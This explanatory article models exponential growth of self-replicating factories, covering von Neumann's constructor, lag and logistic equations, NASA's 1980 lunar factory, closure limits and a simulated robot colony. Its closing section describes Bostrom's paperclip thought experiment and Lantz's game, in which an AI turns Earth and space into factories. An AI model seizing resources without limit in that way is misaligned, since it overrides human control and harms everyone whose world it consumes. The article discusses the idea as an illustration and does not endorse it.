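# Exponential growth in self-replicating factories and how simple simulations model it

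## Self-replicating factories and the arithmetic of compounding production

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that can together build another set like themselves. Each new set can help build more, so production compounds like interest. No single machine has to copy itself. A furnace cannot make a furnace, but a furnace, a lathe, a wiring bench and a few dozen other machines might together make one of each. Engineers have proposed such factories for the Moon, the planets and molecular-scale manufacturing. Economists apply similar arithmetic to whole economies, and some arguments about how quickly an AI in control of machinery could gather resources also rely on it.

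*Catalytic Buffering for Optimal Scheduling of Self-Replication* (Pugatch, 2014) distinguishes self-replicating factories from ordinary production lines, where processing units turn raw material into products. In a self-replicating factory, the products are the processing units themselves, so once every unit has finished its tasks, there are at least two of each. Pugatch's example is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which takes in nutrients, duplicates its contents and splits in two.

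A factory can double without copying itself exactly. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), a proposal for plants on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or the asteroids, counts a factory as doubled when its mass, energy production and output of machines have all doubled. People would run these plants on site or remotely. The most complicated machinery would still come from Earth, so the design has less than full closure (the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a factory can supply for its copies). The decisive quantities in the proposal are the doubling time and the mass of the seed, the first stock of machines that must be delivered before growth can start.

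### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such a machine in lectures in the late 1940s. A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a plan of itself. If the plan is part of the machine, the plan has to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate* compares the problem to an architect's attempt to draw a perfect blueprint of the studio that contains the blueprint. Von Neumann solved it by using the plan twice, first as instructions to follow and then as marks to copy without interpreting them. In the architect's case, the blueprint includes a photocopier. The builders construct the new studio and its photocopier, then copy the blueprint and leave the copy inside.

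Von Neumann, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, divided a self-reproducing machine into a constructor, a copier and a controller. The constructor reads a description and builds what it describes from loose parts floating around it. The copier turns one description into two. The controller switches the other two on in turn. If the trio is given a description of itself, the controller runs the copier to duplicate the description, then runs the constructor to build a second trio, which uses up one of the two copies. The controller then attaches the remaining copy to the new trio and releases both. By this count, the parent has no description left and cannot reproduce again. Parent and offspring can both keep reproducing, and their numbers can compound, only if there is one extra copy at the start.

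Von Neumann also thought that a machine below some critical size, probably millions of elementary parts, can build only things simpler than itself. Above that size, he thought, construction "can become explosive". He meant that machines could build more complex and capable machines, not that their number would grow rapidly.

The constructor shows that a self-replicating factory is logically possible, but not how fast it could multiply. Its parts arrive ready-made and in unlimited supply, and *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, points out that the design has no provision for fuel or energy and cannot repair itself. Jun, Si and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology*, add that von Neumann left out scheduling, since his machine does one job after another and he did not ask which jobs could overlap. A factory's rate of multiplication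 depends largely on which jobs can overlap, how much each machine makes and how long machines last.

### A growth loop for a spreadsheet

The simplest simulation has a stock of machines and three rates. Output per unit is what one machine makes in a year, measured in machines. The reinvestment share is the fraction of output that goes into new machines and not to customers. Wear is the fraction of the stock that breaks down each year. One spreadsheet row stands for one year, and each row follows from the row above it:

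next year's stock = stock + (stock × output per unit × reinvestment share) − (stock × wear)

A factory starts with 100 machines, each of which makes one machine's worth of goods per year. It turns half of its output into new machines and loses 10% of its stock to wear each year, so the stock grows by 40% a year. A second factory starts with 100 of the same machines but sells everything it makes and replaces nothing. These rates are illustrative.

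| Year | Stock, half of output reinvested | Sold that year | Stock, nothing reinvested | Sold that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 140 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 196 | 98 | 81 | 81 |
| 5 | 538 | 269 | 59 | 59 |
| 10 | 2,893 | 1,446 | 35 | 35 |
| 15 | 15,557 | 7,778 | 21 | 21 |
| 20 | 83,668 | 41,834 | 12 | 12 |

The reinvesting factory gives up half its sales at the start, but it sells more per year than its rival from year 2. By the end of its fourth year of trading, it has also sold more in total, 355 machines' worth compared with its rival's 344.

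Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, write the growth rate as a birth rate minus a death rate. If the difference is positive, the number of machines grows exponentially; if it is negative, the number declines exponentially; and if it is zero, the number stays constant. With the rates above, a factory that reinvested exactly 10% of its output would stay at 100 machines forever. A factory that reinvests everything grows as fast as its technology allows; the same limit for an economy with many goods is the von Neumann growth rate. The loop also holds output per machine fixed. If machines became more productive or took fewer resources to build as their number grew, the doubling time would shrink and growth would be faster than exponential.

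The growth rate, g, is the fraction by which the stock grows per year with continuous compounding. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by g. The 40% yearly steps in the table correspond to a g of 0.336 and a doubling time of 2.06 years.

The yearly step is also an assumption, and it lowers the result because it keeps every new machine idle until the end of the year in which the factory builds it. If the same loop runs in monthly steps, with a twelfth of each rate, the stock after ten years is about 5,115 machines instead of 2,893.

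### Replication time and doubling time

Replication time is the time one unit takes to build one complete copy. It equals doubling time only if the copy starts work exactly when it is finished, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

If a factory takes a year to build a copy of itself, and each copy starts work only when complete, one factory becomes two after a year, four after two years and eight after three. Freitas and Merkle then ask what happens if finished components start work while the rest of the copy is under construction, as a new lathe could in a half-built plant. If the year is split into two stages, the parent builds half a copy in the first six months, and that half then starts building too. By the end of the year, the parent has completed the copy and the early half has added a quarter of another, for a total of 2.25 factories. The total is 2.37 with three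 stages and 2.44 with four. As the stages get shorter, it approaches e, about 2.718, which is also the factor by which a bank account grows in a year at 100% interest with continuous compounding. Growth by a factor of e per year means doubling every 0.69 years.

Delays slow growth. In Fibonacci's puzzle, rabbits need one period to mature before they breed. A factory that needed a year of commissioning after a year of construction would follow the same sequence, doubling about every 1.44 years. These small differences in timing compound. After 20 replication times, there would be somewhat over ten thousand factories with the commissioning delay, about a million if each factory started replicating on completion, and nearly half a billion if each part were used as soon as it was made.

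RepRap, a project to design 3D printers that print many of their own parts, offers a practical case. RepRap's *Doubling time* estimates that printing the parts for one machine of its Mendel design takes 36 hours. It puts a realistic generation at one week, because somebody must also assemble the new printer, calibrate it, load it with material and set it printing. If the number of printers doubles every week, one printer becomes more than eight billion in 33 weeks, enough for everyone on Earth. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes enough people willing to assemble the machines and enough motors, computers and raw materials, none of which the printers make. Limits on these supplies and on willing assemblers explain much of why not everyone who wants a printer already has one.

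Freitas and Merkle show that if making two copies at once takes a factory twice as long as making one, building them one at a time is faster, because the first copy can start helping sooner. *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) explains that a larger seed does not make growth faster, because two machines make twice as much as one but also have to make two machines to double. A seed ten times larger saves the first 3.3 doublings but does not shorten the later ones.

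### What a lag does to growth

Most real equipment spends time in transit, in construction or in testing before it produces anything. The lag, L, is the time between committing resources to a new unit and that unit starting to produce. Let each machine put out r machines' worth of new equipment per year, with everything reinvested and no wear. The machines that come into service today are the ones that an earlier stock began L years ago, so

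rate of increase now = r × (stock L years ago).

If the stock is growing steadily at rate g, then the stock L years ago was smaller than today's by the factor exp(−gL). Substituting this gives

g = r·exp(−gL).

The unknown g appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves for it by trial and error or with the Lambert W function. Jun and colleagues use the same equation for bacteria, but express r and L in terms of how many jobs overlap and how long the longest unavoidable chain of jobs takes.

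| Lag in years | g if r = 1 per year | Doubling time in years | g if r = 10 per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 10.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 2.65 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.22 | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.63 | 1.10 | 0.63 |

With r = 1, a half-year lag gives almost the same result as the factory that takes a year to copy itself, where each copy starts work when finished. This is because the average hour of work in a year-long construction job is done about half a year before the new factory produces anything.

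The right-hand columns matter more for claims about runaway growth. With a one-year lag, a tenfold increase in machine output raises g only about threefold, from 0.57 to 1.75, and a hundredfold increase raises it only to 3.39. The faster the stock grows, the smaller it was, relative to its present size, when today's new machines were ordered, so the more the lag slows growth. Beyond a certain point, the way to grow faster is to shorten the lag. Anyone who forecasts a very short doubling time from fast machines therefore also has to explain how sites, power connections and testing would speed up with them.

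A slow input has a similar effect. Pugatch models a cell in which several production processes run in parallel, and the cell has doubled only when the slowest one finishes. Extra capacity in the others does not shorten the doubling time. The input in shortest supply is called the bottleneck, and it limits how fast the whole system can grow.

The equation gives only the steady rate. Jun and colleagues note that a newly disturbed system overshoots and undershoots for a while before it settles, so a factory's growth in its first few years may be a poor guide to its long-run g.

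### Why steady growth looks sudden

The reinvesting factory in the table above grew by 40% every year. It added 40 machines in the first year and 23,905 in the last, reaching 83,668 at year 20. People see amounts more readily than ratios, and an amount that grows in proportion to itself stays negligible for most of its history. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the same growth is a straight line with no jump.

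Bartlett's *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* gives the standard illustration of exponential growth. A bacterium that divides once a minute is put in a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. The bacteria do not fill 1% of the bottle until after 11:53. At 11:55 the bottle is 3% full, as Boing Boing's *The bacteria-in-a-bottle thought experiment that explains why we're bad at seeing disaster* (2026) recounts; Bartlett, a physicist, gave the lecture containing this example 1,742 times over 36 years. The bottle is half full at 11:59, and one four times as large would be full only two minutes later than the original, at 12:02.

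Growing from 1% to 100% of any fixed total takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings, and the last doubling adds half of the total. This takes about six and a half years if the doubling time is one year, and more than a century if it is 20 years. Whether observers experience the growth as a jump therefore depends on the doubling time and on when they start paying attention. A factory that grows from one machine to a billion spends 78% of that time below 1% of its final size.

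The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* applies this arithmetic to the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all human DNA. Halfway through the planned 15 years, researchers had collected 1% of the genome. The data was doubling every year, and seven more doublings would take it past 100%. The project finished two years early. The arithmetic is right, and the case shows how badly a straight-line projection can fail. But the example was chosen after the project had succeeded, and a project about to stop doubling would have looked the same at the halfway mark.

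### The S-shaped curve

Nothing can keep doubling forever. Pianka calculates in *Exponential Population Growth* that *E. coli*, dividing every 20 minutes with unlimited food, would cover the Earth's surface a foot deep in 36 hours and eight feet deep an hour later. In the growth experiments that Jun and colleagues review, however, the mass of cells in a flask first lags while the bacteria adjust, then grows exponentially, and levels off when the nutrients run out.

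The usual model of this is the logistic curve. It takes the exponential loop and multiplies growth by the share of room still left. If C is the ceiling,

rate of increase = g × stock × (1 − stock/C).

While the stock of machines is small, the bracketed term is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When the stock reaches half the ceiling, the term is one half and the stock gains the most machines per unit of time. Growth then slows towards zero, so a plot of the stock over time is S-shaped.

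How suddenly growth reaches its limit depends on whether it slows down first. In Bartlett's bottle, the bacteria double at full speed until the bottle is full, so they fill the second half in one minute. Logistic growth slows as it nears the limit. The climb from 1% to 50% of the limit takes 6.6 of the original doubling times, and the climb from 50% to 99% takes just as long. Anyone who claims that half of all growth would come in the final doubling period is therefore assuming that growth doesn't slow before it reaches the limit.

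Some limits slow growth without producing an S-shaped curve. Freitas and Merkle write that uninterrupted exponential growth requires plentiful inputs, somewhere to put the waste, freedom to move and spread, and a low enough death rate. They describe identical units spreading over a flat surface, with each new unit touching its parent. Even with hexagonal units, the best case, doubling stops after five generations because the inner units have neighbours on every side. Only the units at the edge can still reproduce, so the total then grows with the square of time. Scattering seeds over widely separated sites delays this slowdown but doesn't prevent it.

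Forecasters can learn almost nothing about the top of an S-curve from its early part. Suppose that a stock of ten machines has a g of 0.4 and a logistic ceiling of either 1,000 or 10,000. Its current growth rate is 39.6% with the lower ceiling and just under 40% with the higher one. Any ordinary error in counting machines would hide the difference.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that better measurement does not always help in estimating a growth curve's ceiling. They construct a family of curves that grow at the full exponential rate until they reach half their ceiling, then begin to slow. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide exactly at first, so even an infinite number of error-free readings from that stretch could not tell them apart. In principle, three perfect readings determine a true logistic curve, but a forecaster who assumes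 the logistic form for convenience gets a definite ceiling from the assumption, not the data. Once growth has passed its midpoint, the data can be used to estimate the ceiling well but the original growth rate only poorly.

The resulting forecasts tend to predict that growth will level off sooner than it does. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, and until the real turning point arrived, the estimates kept falling close to the date of the forecast. Forecasters have made the same mistake with real data. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising, and later forecasters repeatedly predicted that the peak was near. A peer-reviewed model from July 2020 forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, and by September 2021 the count was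 at least ten times that.

These failures are evidence against people who predict a slowdown in every exponential. But they don't support forecasts of continued growth, because the same early data fit a limit that is close equally well. A self-replicating factory's limit has to be estimated from the supply of ore, sunlight, land and the parts it cannot make itself, rather than from its growth record.

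## NASA's lunar factory and the simulated robot colonies that followed

In the summer of 1980, a team of engineers and scientists tried to list everything a self-replicating factory on the Moon would need. NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education sponsored the ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara, and *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presented the results. The idea was to land one automated plant and let it grow using lunar soil and sunlight.

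The team worked out two versions. In the first, a complete factory builds copies of itself on neighbouring sites. In the second, a small disc-shaped factory grows outward at its rim and can also build copies to send elsewhere. The detailed estimates of mass and power are for the second version.

### Inside the 100-tonne seed

The seed weighs 100 tonnes and covers a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots, which are modified front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around it and carry the soil inside. A chemical sector separates the minerals and extracts metals and process chemicals, partly by leaching with hydrofluoric acid. A fabrication sector casts parts from aluminium, magnesium, iron and molten basalt and finishes them with lasers. An assembly sector puts the parts together, and mobile robots install the new machines at the rim. Five paving robots use focused sunlight to melt the ground into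 a floor of basalt slabs. A canopy of solar cells hangs three or four metres above the whole plant.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22.0 |
| Paving robots | 12.0 |
| Fabrication | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Radio beacons for navigation | 1.0 |
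| Total | 63.1 to 145.6 |

Power estimates range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal value of 1.7 megawatts. Chemical processing accounts for most of the uncertainty in both mass and power. The total leaves out a three-tonne electronics plant, which the original table lists only in brackets. This omission matters because electronics are among the hardest parts to make away from Earth.

The team picked 100 tonnes as a trial value, partly for engineering reasons and partly for convenience. It fell between the 15 and 433 tonnes that earlier studies had proposed for related designs, and was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the lunar surface. The team also found that some equipment could not be made much smaller. The smallest practical acid-leaching plant weighs about a tonne, and the design needs two at 1.25 tonnes each.

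The one-year replication time was also an assumption. The team specified a plant that makes 100 tonnes of its own components per working year, then estimated that such a plant would weigh between 63 and 146 tonnes. Those estimates are consistent with a replication time of about 0.63 to 1.46 years. Over nine years of doubling, the shorter time would produce roughly 20,000 factories and the longer one roughly 70. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers "only crude estimates" and present the design as a proof of principle.

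### From one factory to a million tonnes a year

The first working year goes on laying the floor and unpacking the seed. After that, the team calculated growth in two ways. In the simpler one, each factory builds its own copy, so the number of factories doubles every working year. In the faster one, all existing factories cooperate on the next one. Two factories finish the next in half a year, three in a third of a year, and so on, so the time needed to reach N factories is

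T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

For large N, this sum grows like the natural logarithm of N. The number of factories therefore multiplies by about 2.72 each working year, which is also the limit when every part starts work as soon as it is finished.

| Calendar years | Working years | Output if each factory copies itself, tonnes per year | Output if all factories cooperate, tonnes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
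| 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 20 | 10 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 30 | 15 | 1,638,400 | 183,542,600 |
| 36 | 18 | 13,107,200 | 3,686,551,700 |

Freitas and Gilbreath write that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in ten years. That figure assumes the faster schedule and counts working years, each of which takes two calendar years in the table, probably because a solar-powered plant on most of the Moon is in the dark half the time. Ordinary doubling would give 51,200 tonnes after 20 calendar years, about 24 times less.

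Full cooperation is also a demanding assumption. By the tenth working year, the formula gives a new working factory about every 43 minutes, with no delay for moving materials, testing, or coordinating more than 12,000 sites on a shared job. Delays like those in ordinary construction would make growth much slower than this.

In the version of the design that builds complete copies, each factory makes three and then switches to useful products. The number of factories grows faster if each makes its copies one after another than if it makes all three at once, because the early copies start replicating sooner. After nine replication times, there are 326 factories instead of 40.

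If the job is big enough, even a factory that copies itself slowly will finish sooner than one that cannot copy itself. Freitas and Merkle describe a task that the Telefactors Working Group at a 1979 workshop set for comparison: make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, enough for 500 gigawatts. A 100-tonne plant that only made solar cells would produce 167 tonnes a year and take 6,000 years. If the plant instead copied itself first, and the number of plants doubled every year for ten years, the resulting 1,024 plants could make all the cells in just under six more years.

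### Closure of matter, energy and information

All these schedules assume full closure, meaning that the factory supplies everything its copies need. Freitas and Gilbreath divide this into matter, energy and information closure. Matter closure means the factory can obtain and shape every material and part. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build the copy. Information closure means it can direct all the work. A factory run by people on Earth could have matter and energy closure without information closure.

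The factory must also make enough of each thing it needs, and make it fast enough. A plant may be able to make ball bearings, but not enough of them, or not within the year. The team proposed that engineers repeatedly look for anything the factory could not make, add machines to make it, and check whether those machines needed anything else it could not make.

This process ends only if making each part on the list requires, on average, less than one new part that is not already there. The list then settles at a finite length, but if the average is one or more, it grows without limit. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of parts and the average is 0.5 in every round. The additions are 500, 250, 125 and so on, and the final list has 2,000 kinds. With an average of 0.9, it has 10,000.

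The team argued that closure must be possible because making a finite number of parts takes only a finite number of machines, and Earth's industrial economy already makes all its own machines. Both points are true, but neither shows that the necessary machines fit into 100 tonnes. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. To settle the question for a particular design, engineers would need a complete list of its parts, down to each size of screw and spring, and a way to make every item.

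The team did calculate closure for chemical elements. The extraction ratio, R, is the mass of lunar soil that the factory must process to get enough of a given element for one kilogram of product:

R = share of the element in the product ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered).

Lunar lowland soil is 6.8% aluminium, and the team assumed that the plant would recover 93% of each element. If a factory were 30% aluminium by mass, an illustrative figure, supplying that aluminium would take 4.7 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so a factory containing 0.1% copper would need 75 kilograms. The plant can extract all its elements from the same soil, so the element that is scarcest relative to demand determines how much soil it needs.

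A factory with the average composition of American industrial materials, which contain 84 elements, would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram built. The lunar design uses 18 elements and needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram built, or about 4,500 tonnes for each 100-tonne copy. In every case the team examined, the factory could get more than 90% of its mass from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram built. The last few per cent required up to a thousand times as much digging as the rest.

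This led the team to suggest that 90 to 95% closure might make more economic sense, with Earth supplying the rest. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had reached 90 to 96% in theory. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts". They include microchips, ball bearings, precision instruments and other things that weigh little but are hard to make.

### Growth on a fixed shipment of parts

A factory that makes 96% of its own mass sounds almost self-sufficient, but the missing 4% can decide how it grows. Suppose that shipments from Earth stay at 4 tonnes a year. Each tonne of imported parts goes into 25 tonnes of new factory, so the most that the colony can add in a year is 100 tonnes, however many machines it has. In general,

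largest yearly addition = yearly shipments ÷ (1 − closure).

The table starts with a 100-tonne factory that could otherwise double every year.

| Year | Stock with full closure, tonnes | Stock with 4 tonnes shipped per year, tonnes | Shipments that doubling would need that year, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 4 |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 8 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 600 | 64 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 1,100 | 2,048 |
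| 20 | 104,857,600 | 2,100 | 2,097,152 |

The colony with fixed shipments and the fully closed colony grow identically in the first year, so a one-year demonstration would show a factory doubling on schedule, with no sign that growth was about to turn linear. By year 10, the colony with fixed shipments has about 1% of the mass of the fully closed one.

Wear can stop growth altogether. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year and replacements need the same share of imported parts, a stock of 1,000 tonnes needs 100 tonnes of replacements a year, which use up all the imported parts.

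Better closure raises the limit. At 98%, the same 4 tonnes would support 200 tonnes of growth a year, and at 99%, 400 tonnes, but the colony would still grow by a fixed amount each year. Exponential growth can continue only if closure keeps improving towards 100% or shipments grow exponentially. If shipments rise by 10% a year, the colony's long-run growth rate is 10% a year, however fast its machines can work.

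Measuring closure by mass can also mislead. Mikhail Shubov, in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, doubts that a lunar base could make solar cells, because they need semiconductor layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. He suggests shipping bare cells from Earth and covering them with lunar glass. Bare cells produced 1,700 watts per kilogram in 1989. At that rate, the cells for NASA's 1.7-megawatt factory would weigh about one tonne, or 1% of the seed. A design could therefore be 99% closed by mass and still be unable to power its copies if the shipments stopped.

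### Running out of free sides

A factory that made every part itself would still need somewhere to put the next one. If copies can go only on adjacent sites, doubling stops after five generations for hexagonal units, and Freitas and Merkle put the limit at four for squares and three for triangles. (Freitas and Gilbreath's shorter account implies six for hexagons, but a neighbour's growth closes off the sixth side before the unit can use it.)

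For one layout of square units, the total after n generations is 2n² − 6n + 8, once growth is under way.

| Generations | Units if nothing gets in the way | Square units with copies only on adjacent sites |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 688 |

As with the fixed shipments, early growth looks the same in both columns. The layout sets the limit, so improving the machines would not change it.

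Freitas and Gilbreath reply that a real factory's inner units need not sit idle, because roads, conveyors and cables could connect them to the edge, where they could keep contributing to construction. This weakens the geometric limit considerably, but the transport system then has to carry an increasing load. In the disc-shaped design, all the soil comes from the pit at the rim. If the disc doubles in area every year, its rim moves outward by 25 metres in the first year and by 560 metres in the tenth. After ten doublings, the factory needs 1,024 times as much soil, but its rim is only 32 times as long, so 32 times as much soil has to cross each metre of rim. The average trip is also 32 times as long.

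The NASA team also allowed for sending seeds to distant sites, so the next limit on growth is the Moon's surface area. About three billion seed-sized units would cover the whole surface. This would take about 22 working years on the cooperative schedule and 32 on the simple doubling schedule.

### Designs that keep people in charge

The NASA team focused on full autonomy because it was the harder technical problem. They noted that people could instead run the machinery from Earth, or live in the factory and help it reproduce. Shubov's guided factory would use remote operators for the Moon and on-site crews elsewhere.

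Shubov defines seed mass and doubling time but gives no value for either, so his proposal is hard to compare with the NASA design on these measures. He says that a factory that doubles in less than a year could become a large colony within two decades, and that after 10 to 12 doublings the colony would contain several million tonnes of structures and machinery. If "several million" means three to five million, the seed would have a mass of roughly 700 to 5,000 tonnes, or 7 to 50 times that of NASA's. He expects the initial setup alone to take about ten years.

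| | NASA's growing lunar factory | Guided factory |
|---|---|---|
| Seed mass | 100 tonnes | Not set; roughly 700 to 5,000 tonnes implied |
| Doubling time | 1 working year, or 0.69 with full cooperation | Not set; under 1 year hoped for |
| Control | Automatic | Crew on site or operators on Earth |
| Parts from Earth | None in the growth schedule | The most complicated machinery |

Shubov does offer some evidence about speed, based on how long industrial machines take to process their own mass of product. A 25-tonne machine for making thin steel pipe takes two days, as does a plate-rolling machine, while machines for making nuts take 10 to 26 days. Since most parts pass through about five machines and robotic assemblers, he estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole sequence. If he is right, shaping metal would take up little of a one-year doubling time, and the bottleneck would probably be in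 mining, refining, power or assembly.

The estimate depends on making parts in bulk with specialised machines, all of which the seed would have to include or import. General-purpose 3D printers would reduce the number of different machines needed, but they are much slower. One metal printer in Shubov's comparison weighs 600 kilograms and prints 1 to 5 cubic centimetres an hour, so it would take 1.7 to 8.7 years of continuous work to print its own mass in steel.

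Keeping people in charge removes the need for information closure, but it turns labour into another imported input. Shubov expects the crew to slightly less than double each time the factory doubles, reaching tens of thousands of astronauts after 10 to 12 doublings. If transport from Earth can't keep pace, the shortage of people slows growth just as a shortage of microchips would. Remote operation from Earth is easier to expand, but it still needs more operators for more machines.

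*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) describes a compromise that starts with equipment on the Moon that people operate remotely and that cannot fully replicate. Later generations of machines make more of their own parts and need less supervision, until the industry reaches full closure. The plan requires landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years, an eighth of the mass of NASA's seed. By the end, the industry would have between 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots and 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots.

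The small landed mass is attractive, but the high forecast is more than 250 times the low one. If all 12 tonnes arrived at the start, the low figure would mean doubling every 5.4 years and the high one every 1.7 years. Because the equipment arrives gradually, the actual doubling times would have to be somewhat shorter. Modest differences in growth rate therefore determine whether the industry ends up the size of a workshop or a small industrial town.

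### A simulated robot colony

None of these designs includes much detail on how to divide the work among the machines. A computer simulation published in 2021 explored this question with colonies of up to about 170 robots. Every robot can collect raw material. Printers can also turn it into parts, assemblers can also build new robots, and replicators can do all three. Building the simplest type, which only collects, takes one unit of parts that the colony cannot print, such as motors and processors, two units of printed parts, and two time steps of assembly. Each extra ability adds the same amounts again.

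The colony starts with 300 units of unprintable parts, 100 printed parts and 50 units of raw material, with another 500 units of raw material around it. Each step a robot spends collecting carries a 1% chance that it is lost. Each step it spends printing or assembling carries a 0.1% chance that it loses the ability it is using. The first robots are more reliable because they come from a factory.

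The researchers compared six ways to organise a colony and ran each one 100 times. The first four columns below give each one's setup and average results. The last column gives the calculated number of robots that the 300 units of unprintable parts could supply.

| Organisation | Robots at step 30 | Robots at step 50 | Robots at step 70 | Limit from unprintable parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one original replicator builds | 13 | 19 | 28 | 300 |
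| Only one original printer and assembler build | 14 | 20 | 29 | 300 |
| Every new robot is a replicator | 16 | 39 | 84 | 100 |
| New robots are printers or assemblers | 41 | 129 | 137 | 150 |
| Replicators and simple collectors | 23 | 66 | 142 | 150 |
| Printers, assemblers and simple collectors | 44 | 164 | 166 | About 180 |

When only the original machines could build, growth stayed slow and roughly steady, since a larger colony had no more builders than a small one. Specialised robots multiplied fastest because a printer or assembler takes four steps to assemble and can start useful work sooner than a replicator, which takes six. The specialised colonies also had a small head start, though, with two original robots instead of one.

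The fastest colonies had almost stopped growing by step 70, close to the limit in the last column, because they had used up their initial motors and processors. Most of the remaining gap was due to lost robots. Doubling the unprintable parts in the basic robot reduced the final size of the colony of printers and assemblers from 137 robots to 91. A one-off stock of vitamin parts therefore limits how large a colony can get, while a colony that receives regular shipments can keep growing, but only by a limited amount each year.

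Reliability had an even larger effect. When assemblers had a 15% chance of breaking down at each step, the colony of printers and assemblers had 17 robots at step 70, slightly fewer than the 18 in the colony with a single original assembler. The number of builders cannot grow unless each one produces more than one new builder, on average, before it fails. At a 15% risk, an assembler has a 52% chance of surviving the four steps needed to build one robot, and it completes about 1.1 robots on average before breaking. About half of those are assemblers, so each generation of builders is roughly half the size of the last. The original machines have a tenth of the risk of breaking down, so they do most of the building over the long run.

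Copying errors would matter more in a longer run. Each robot has a quality score from zero to one and stops working below 0.5. A new robot usually scores the same as its builder or lower, and the default settings imply an average loss of about 0.06 per generation, so a typical line of copies would fall below 0.5 after about eight generations. The colonies ran out of parts at about the point where these losses would have become serious.

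The simulation leaves out several of the hardest problems. It does not model energy supply, and distance does not affect travel, so a crowded colony works as well as a small one. All unprintable parts are interchangeable, so a colony can never have too many motors and too few processors. Robot designs do not change, and robots never fail for reasons unrelated to their tasks. The units of material and time are also arbitrary. The results can help a designer choose how to organise robots, but they cannot give a doubling time for a real colony.

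### What engineers have built

Freitas and Gilbreath set out four stages for developing a self-replicating factory, which can also be used to judge real machines. In the first, a robot assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts, copies its program into the new robot and switches it on. The copy must then do the same, to prove that it too can reproduce. In the second stage, the robot also makes other products. In the third, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make its own parts and the machines that make them. In the fourth, it starts from soil and ore.

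Engineers have partly achieved the first and third stages, but in different machines. In 2003, a team demonstrated a semi-autonomous robot, built from LEGO Mindstorms kits, that assembled copies of itself under supervision from parts that included ready-made motors and electronics. RepRap printers can make parts but cannot assemble them.

Snappy, a RepRap design whose frame clips together, contains about 3.1 kilograms of printed plastic and 1.64 kilograms of motors, electronics and other parts that it cannot print. Its closure by mass is therefore about 65%, before counting the plastic filament, the electricity and the person who builds it. The 2021 simulation paper describes a modified Snappy, made as an illustration, and a small tracked robot that could find a spool of filament by its colour. The robot could not pick up the spool, and the printer had no automatic assembly.

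*Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that full closure requires a factory to make every component of itself, as well as every tool needed to make those components. As a starting point on the Moon, the paper proposes RESOLVE, a 72-kilogram package for extracting water ice and producing oxygen from lunar soil. RESOLVE would test one early step in materials processing but would not manufacture any parts.

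Shubov wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet built a self-replicating factory. He thought a fully autonomous one might come only after people had colonised the Solar System by other means.

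## Universal Paperclips, a game in which an AI builds factories

*Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game released in 2017 by the American designer Frank Lantz, lets players run an imaginary self-replicating factory. The player acts as an AI in charge of a small paperclip business. The AI begins by making clips one at a time and can end by turning all the matter in the universe into them. Most of the rules are simple enough to work through by hand, and they show several ways growth can stall and then leap.

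The game takes its premise from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal was to make paperclips. The AI would have no reason to stop once its owners had enough, so it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom chose a trivial goal to show that great intelligence does not guarantee sensible aims. The thought experiment also illustrates the argument that most goals are easier to reach with more resources. Bostrom did not say what resources a factory would require or how quickly the AI would expand, so Lantz had to choose numbers for both. The game has three stages with quite different growth rules.

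### Stage one: sales pay for machines

In the first stage, the AI sells clips to people. The player sets the price, buys wire by the spool and spends the profits on AutoClippers, machines that each make one clip per second. This works like the reinvesting factory, except that the output must be sold to buy new machines. A machine's payback time, the time it takes to earn back its price, corresponds to replication time. If the business spends all its profits on machines as they come in, its growth rate is one divided by the payback time.

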